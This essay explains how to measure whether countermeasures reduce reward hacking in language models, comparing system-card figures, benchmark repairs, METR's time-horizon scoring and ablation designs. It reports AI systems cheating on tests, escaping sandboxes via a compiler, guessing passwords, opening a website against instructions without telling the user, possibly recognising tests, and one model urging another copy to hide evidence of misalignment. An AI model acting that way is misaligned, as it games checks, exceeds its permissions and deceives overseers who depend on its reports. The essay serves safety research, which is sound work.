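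Raw percentage points are a poor measure of size because untreated models hack at different rates in different settings. The share of avoidable hacking that the countermeasure removed is a better one. The calculation is the same as for held-out exploits, with U and T again the untreated and treated hack rates, but the patched run's rate, P, replaces the rate before training:

(U − T) / (U − P)

By this measure, the improved judge removed essentially all the avoidable hacking in both medical chat, where the fall was 23 points, and biographies, where it was 86 points. The improved probe removed all of it in medical chat and about a tenth in biographies. Both monitors reduced hacking in every case, but only the judge removed a similar share in both settings. It is unclear whether the ranking of the two monitors held, because they were nearly tied in medical chat.

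Agreement in ranking is weak evidence when there are few countermeasures. Two will come out in the same order half the time by chance, and four will do so once in 24. Rankings may also hold only roughly. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on their leaderboard for deception. The untreated model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. The benchmark scores separated bad methods from decent ones but didn't identify the best of the decent ones. The same held roughly for prompt injection, the only other failure they checked this way. Neither result concerns reward hacking.

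A failed transfer is informative if the untreated model hacks in the new setting and the countermeasure was operating there. OpenAI's midtraining study met the second condition, because the documents changed the answers to questions close to their content. Without that result, it would be unclear whether the effect had weakened on less closely related questions or the training had never worked. Chen and colleagues have a useful rule of thumb for the first condition. They used a model for a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, since a higher score leaves little room to improve and a lower one may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested.

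A failure can also come from copying a penalty's size without adjusting it to the reward. A penalty of 3 points equals the reward for a correct program, but it would be three times the 1-point reward for a correct answer in medical chat. Wong and colleagues scaled the penalty to each environment's reward. If a team copied the number instead and the model collapsed, the team would learn that its penalty was too large for that environment, but not whether penalties transfer.

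Failures are most useful when the team can measure their cause. For example, the probe's low catch rate on invented facts explains much of its failure in biographies and suggests what to try next. If a team changes the model, the tasks and the length of training together and the countermeasure fails, it can't tell which change was responsible.

### The case for small models and the case against

The strongest argument for small models is that researchers can repeat and control the experiments. They can train with ten seeds, label every hack exactly and let untreated models hack without much danger. Outsiders can also check the results, which they can't do with a developer's private model. Experiments on small models can also expose weaknesses that probably exist in large ones. Qwen3-4B learned to get hacks past a judge nearly 60 times its size, and there is no obvious reason this would be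 harder for a more capable model.

Critics can reply that precise measurements of the wrong model are worth little. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that while biologists can compare mice with people, alignment researchers can't compare their models with the future systems that worry them. Golechha and colleagues suggest producing the bad behaviour in a way that could plausibly happen in real training, hoping that the model's internal workings will then roughly match those of future systems. That is a sensible guide to designing an experiment, but nobody has shown that it makes the results carry over to those systems.

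Another argument against relying on small models is that results often change from one test to another. Replications disagree about spillover even among open models, the effect of midtraining shrank in OpenAI's larger test, and some failures of long-running agents didn't appear in any earlier evaluation. A countermeasure that passes every small test could still fail on an exploit that only a frontier model can find.

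Much of this disagreement came to light because the models were cheap enough for several teams to experiment on. The disagreement is a reason to test more model families and sizes. Testing only at the frontier would leave one or two unrepeated runs, uncertain labels and no outside check. But even many small runs can't rule out exploits that only a frontier model can find, so a developer who relies on a countermeasure still has to test it on a branch of the real run and read samples of the rollouts during that run.

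## Explaining a fall in hacking between model versions

Few people outside a model's developer see the results of a branch of a real training run. They see system cards, in which developers publish the results of tests on a new model and often compare its hacking with that of earlier versions. A lower rate may not be due to the countermeasures, because the two versions also differ in their pretraining text, training tasks and abilities, and the test may have changed. A reader therefore needs to establish whether the new model hacks less than the old one under the same conditions, and then which change in training was responsible.

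### What developers have reported

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, gives hacking rates from training. Claude Opus 4.8 read episodes sampled from every training step, looked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and judged whether each attempt earned reward. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, gives rates from an earlier comparison of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no honest solution.

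| Newer model | Older models | Measure | Newer | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 | cheating that earned reward, coding environments | about 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.6 | final report contradicts the work done | 0.18% | 0.59% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | the same, with an instruction not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
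| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | the same, with an instruction not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

How much hacking fell on impossible tasks depends on the prompt. On the computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview's hack rate was 10.7 points lower than Opus 4.6's under a neutral prompt and 27.8 points lower when the prompt forbade hacking, partly because Opus 4.6 hacked more with that instruction than without it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better obedience to an explicit rule, which helps little when the prompt doesn't include one.

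Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of environments, which may explain some of the differences between models. For credential misuse, for example, the classifier flagged none of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a fixed set of older environments, but 0.43% over the full training mix, which includes newer ones.

The environments may also explain much of the fall in rewarded cheating. Opus 4.8 flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every recent model compared, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Even a drop from 28% to 20% would be a fall of only 29%, while rewarded cheating fell by at least half. If the two figures describe similar environments, much of the fall came from attempts that no longer earned reward, which is little evidence of a change in the model's tendency to cheat. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 used leaked answers without disclosing it to the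 user at about the same rate as most earlier models, though significantly less often than Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, is harder to compare because it gives no rates. It reports cases of editing or deleting tests in order to pass, found by using models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes. Hacking rose with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

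Anthropic doesn't attribute Mythos 5.1's lower cheating rate to any particular countermeasure. It does describe measures against hacking in computer use, where Mythos 5.1 hacked in around 15% of attempts at new tasks. Some training environments had shown the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left room for it. It removed these for future runs, added environments that discourage hacking and improved its checks on new ones. All three changes came too late to explain Mythos 5.1's rates. Its successor will be trained with all three, so if it hacks less, the lower rate alone won't show which change was responsible. The same problem applies to the changes OpenAI planned after the July incident.

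Ulurmak and Kurban sensibly treat a system card as authoritative about the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

### Repaired environments and changed tests

The simplest rival explanation for a fall in hacking is that someone fixed the flaws in the test tasks. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data or searching logs. Thaman then hardened the environments by randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the files used for scoring and restricting access to others. The average exploit rate for the same models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). A developer who repaired its test tasks between two releases could report a similar fall without having changed the model's behaviour.

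A newer model can appear to hack less because the test environment was fixed before it ran. Anthropic's September card describes such a case. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1, and in one of thousands of attempts the model used a compiler to read files outside its isolated environment. The partner searched its records, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, and closed the hole. It ran Opus 5 only after the fix. Opus 5 stayed inside its environment, but Anthropic points out that it has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done with the hole open.

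To tell whether hacking fell because the model changed or because the developer repaired the tests, the developer needs to keep a frozen copy of the tests with the flaws left in and run both versions of the model on it with the same prompts, tools, settings and judge.

Comparing a new model with the rate in the old model's system card can be misleading, because tests change in ways that are hard to see from outside. In July, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker hijacked Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks by hiding instructions in the material the model read. In September, it reported 2.68% for the same model, with the same 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. In the September runs, a safety classifier passed 57% of Opus 5's answered requests to the older Opus 4.8, which may explain part of the rise. Gray Swan, the company that supplies the attacker, also discovered that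 runs labelled "without thinking" let the newest Claude models think, because a default setting had changed. These tests measure resistance to attack, but a hacking test can change in the same way.

Published baselines can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) corrected the rates for its impossible coding tasks in the Claude Opus 4 system card months after publishing them. Anyone who had used the original rates as a baseline for a later model would have miscalculated the difference in hacking between the two models.

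### When the scoring rule decides the comparison

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a comparison can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

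| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of both. The test suite also has few long tasks, with only five of 228 at 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

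A change in cheating can therefore look like a change in ability. Suppose a model cheats on 40 of 100 hard tasks and honestly solves a third of the other 60, which is 20 tasks. Its successor is equally skilled but cheats on only 10, so it honestly solves a third of the other 90, which is 30 tasks.

| Treatment of cheating | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure | 20% | 30% |
| counted as success | 60% | 40% |
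| discarded | 33% | 33% |

The new model appears to have improved by half under one rule and lost a third of its ability under another. Discarding the cheated tasks gives the right answer here, but only because the example assumes that both models cheat on tasks of average difficulty. Because Sol cheated, METR lost data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval became very wide. A developer who reports a fall in hacking alongside a gain in capability should give both results for both versions under each rule.

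### Capable models and familiar tasks

A more capable model may hack less because it can solve the tasks honestly. To test this, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes a hard variant of each step that has the same exploits but requires two to ten times as much honest work. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited flaws in 3.9% of the standard tasks and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. On the hard tasks, the rates were 8.2% and 1.8%. Sonnet 4.5 still hacked less, so the ease of the standard tasks doesn't explain the whole fall, though it partly explains the zero. All 13 models had higher rates on the hard variants, although the small increases for individual models could be chance.

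Greater ability can also increase hacking. Anthropic checked many of its computer-use environments with older, weaker models, which missed some of the hacks that Mythos 5.1 later found. A comparison should therefore include tasks that the models solve honestly at the same rate when the flaw is removed. Impossible tasks are also useful, because greater skill doesn't make an honest pass more likely.

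The new model may also have seen the test in training. The training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 extend to June 2026, so they could include public hacking benchmarks from 2025 and discussions of which answers count as cheating. An older model would not have seen this material. Training environments can also resemble a test without copying it. Anthropic reduces this problem by aiming to keep the prompts, tools and detailed scenarios of its evaluations out of training. However, its new environments for discouraging computer-use hacks target the same kind of behaviour as its tests for those hacks.

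To check whether a fall in hacking extends beyond familiar tests, both the old and new models need to take fresh tests, written after the new model's training data ended by people who did not build its training environments. Suppose the old model's hack rate is 30% on the familiar tests and 32% on the fresh ones, and the new model's rates are 8% and 26% (all invented). The rate fell 22 points on the familiar tests but only 6 on the fresh ones, so most of the apparent improvement doesn't extend beyond tasks like those the new model has seen. Fresh tests become familiar once a developer publishes them or trains against them, so each comparison needs some new tests as well as the set kept fixed across versions.

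### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave well because it realizes it is being tested. Anthropic measures this partly by counting how often a model mentions that possibility in its reasoning. Opus 5 mentioned it less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic says the reasons are unclear. A model that mentions tests less often may suspect them less often, or may suspect them without writing it down.

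Anthropic found evidence of the second possibility. In one case, Opus 5 used a command-line tool to open a website against its instructions and didn't report this to the user. When Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activations into text, the translations suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its action, even though this was not a training task. Such translations are uncertain, so this is a reason for suspicion and not a measurement of how often it happens.

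Anthropic compared how often Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 mention graders in their reasoning on matched tasks. It chose 16 coding environments whose prompts mention no grader or hidden tests, sampled new attempts from Opus 5, and had the same judge read both models' reasoning. The two models mentioned graders at similar rates, which is some evidence that a change in stated awareness of graders doesn't explain differences between them on coding tasks. But Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it will be harder to monitor.

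A more direct check compares behaviour on two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one rewritten to look like ordinary work. For example, the old model might hack 20% of the time on both versions, while the new one hacks 5% of the time on the obvious tests and 15% on the disguised ones. Hacking would then have fallen by 15 points on the obvious tests but only 5 on the disguised ones. The comparison works only if the rewriting leaves the difficulty and the exploit unchanged. It also needs a check that the disguised version reduces signs that the model recognises a test.

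A sharp fall in misbehaviour in a future OpenAI model would in itself worry METR, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than improved. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR took the fact that this was caught as a good sign about OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says outsiders can't use pre-release tests to tell whether a model has improved or learned to avoid detection, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

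### Two models from one base

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which removes several of these rival causes. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, and Thaman ran both on the same tasks with the same software and scoring rules. V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four families of tasks.

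Neither a changed test nor different pretraining text can explain this gap. Greater ability probably doesn't explain it either, since R1-Zero succeeded slightly more often than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%) and still hacked far more. That leaves the training after pretraining, which differed in more than one way. V3's developers relied mainly on training by imitation, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to hack, imitation may have taught V3 not to, or both.

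Thaman acknowledges this and calls the result strong evidence of an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning. A clean test would need two more models from the same base, one with neither kind of training and one with both. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Agreement across four families of tasks doesn't account for that variation, because all four were measured on the same pair of models.

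The comparison shows that two models with a common base can differ more than twentyfold in hacking on identical tasks. This helps in judging claims about model versions, because a developer that changes its training recipe could unintentionally cause a large fall or rise in hacking.

### Several countermeasures applied together

Xiaomi's report on its MiMo-V2.6 models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes countermeasures in unusual detail but applies them all at once. In early experiments on repairing software, the models often looked up the published fix. In one case, a model installed a newer release of the program it was supposed to repair and inspected the corrected code. Xiaomi responded with five measures:

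- It turned such cases into corrective examples, in which the model notices its faulty reasoning and returns to the task, and included them in training before reinforcement learning.
- It cleaned the environments by deleting leftover solutions and later versions of the code, blocked access to the network and told the model not to look up existing solutions.
- It sent a separate "hack agent" to search the cleaned environments for exploits, repaired what it found and repeated this until the agent found none.
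- It audited attempts throughout reinforcement learning and used the results for further repairs.
- A grading model set the reward to zero for confirmed hacks in part of the coding tasks.

Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both the smaller Flash model and the larger Pro model. At about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2% would still be 500 hacks per step, so the hack agent's final clean result did not mean that no exploits were left.

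We can't tell how much each of the five measures contributed to this low rate. The corrective examples may have made the model unlikely to look for fixes, or the cleaning may have left almost none to find. Either would produce the same curve. Xiaomi says that the corrective examples improved the model's alignment, but doesn't compare hack rates with and without them. The 2% figure also depends on the grader that was part of the countermeasure, so it may leave out hacks that the countermeasure missed.

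Xiaomi compared training with and without its online grader, using Flash on coding tasks only. It reported pass rates, the length of attempts and the number of steps for the two runs, but not hack rates. Its separate audits found fewer doubtful workarounds, such as code that hides errors, in the run with the grader. The grader both cancelled the reward for hacks and ranked honest solutions by quality, so a difference in hack rates would not have shown which of the two caused it.

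Xiaomi could separate the effect of the corrective examples from that of the cleaning by training four models, one with only the examples, one with only the cleaning, one with both and one with neither. It would have to test all four in the same uncleaned environments, because a model can't use a leaked fix that the cleaning has removed. Reinforcement learning for Flash cost Xiaomi about $0.9 million, so four full runs would cost about $3.6 million without repeats. The grader comparison used 128 tasks per step instead of 1,568, and runs that small would make several repeats affordable.

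### When two effects overlap

Suppose a team does this experiment with five runs per condition and measures how often each model hacks a frozen set of flawed tests. The hack rates are invented.

| | Uncleaned training environments | Cleaned training environments |
|---|---|---|
| No corrective examples | 40% | 12% |
| Corrective examples | 16% | 10% |

Used alone, the corrective examples lower hacking by 24 points and the cleaning lowers it by 28. Together they lower it by 30, which is 22 points less than the sum of their separate effects. Having less hacking left to remove explains only part of this gap. The examples alone leave 40% of the original hacking, and the cleaning alone leaves 30%. If each removed the same share of whatever the other left, the hacking rate would fall from 40% to 4.8% (40% × 0.4 × 0.3), but the observed rate is 10%. The two measures probably prevent much of the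 same learning, since a model that rarely finds a leaked fix in training has few hacks for the examples to discourage.

A removal experiment, which takes one countermeasure away from the full set, would make each measure look less important. Without the corrective examples, hacking rises by 2 points, from 10% to 12%. Without the cleaning, it rises by 6 points. A team that ran only these two experiments could account for 8 points of the 30-point fall, and might conclude that neither measure mattered much and drop the corrective examples. That would do little harm as long as the cleaning stayed thorough, but the table shows that the examples reduce hacking by 24 points when the environments are full of leaks.

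The effect of the examples is 2 points or 24, depending on what else is in place. Averaging the two gives 13 points for the examples, and the same method gives 17 for the cleaning, which together make up the full 30. These averages are a fair way to divide the credit, but they don't predict what will happen if the team removes one measure. To predict that, the team needs the row or column that matches its real training.

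The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* applied each of its four repairs to the test environments on its own. The best single repair lowered the exploit rate by 41.5% and the second best by 36.9%, while all four together lowered it by 87.7%. Thaman concludes that the repairs block different kinds of exploit. To find out whether any of them is redundant when the others are in place, he would also have to run a removal experiment, taking each one out of the full set in turn.

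Measuring overlaps precisely takes many runs. If hack rates have a standard deviation of 8 points between runs of the same condition (an invented figure), five runs per condition give a 95% margin of about ±11 points on the difference between two conditions and ±15 on the overlap. The experiment would establish that the effects overlap, but it couldn't distinguish a 2-point effect from none.

Xiaomi used five countermeasures, which can be combined in 32 ways, so testing every combination five times would take 160 runs. A smaller design needs 35 runs, five for each of seven conditions: no countermeasures, all five, and five that each leave one out. If the full set works well but leaving out any single measure makes little difference, the measures probably substitute for one another, and the team should next remove them in pairs.
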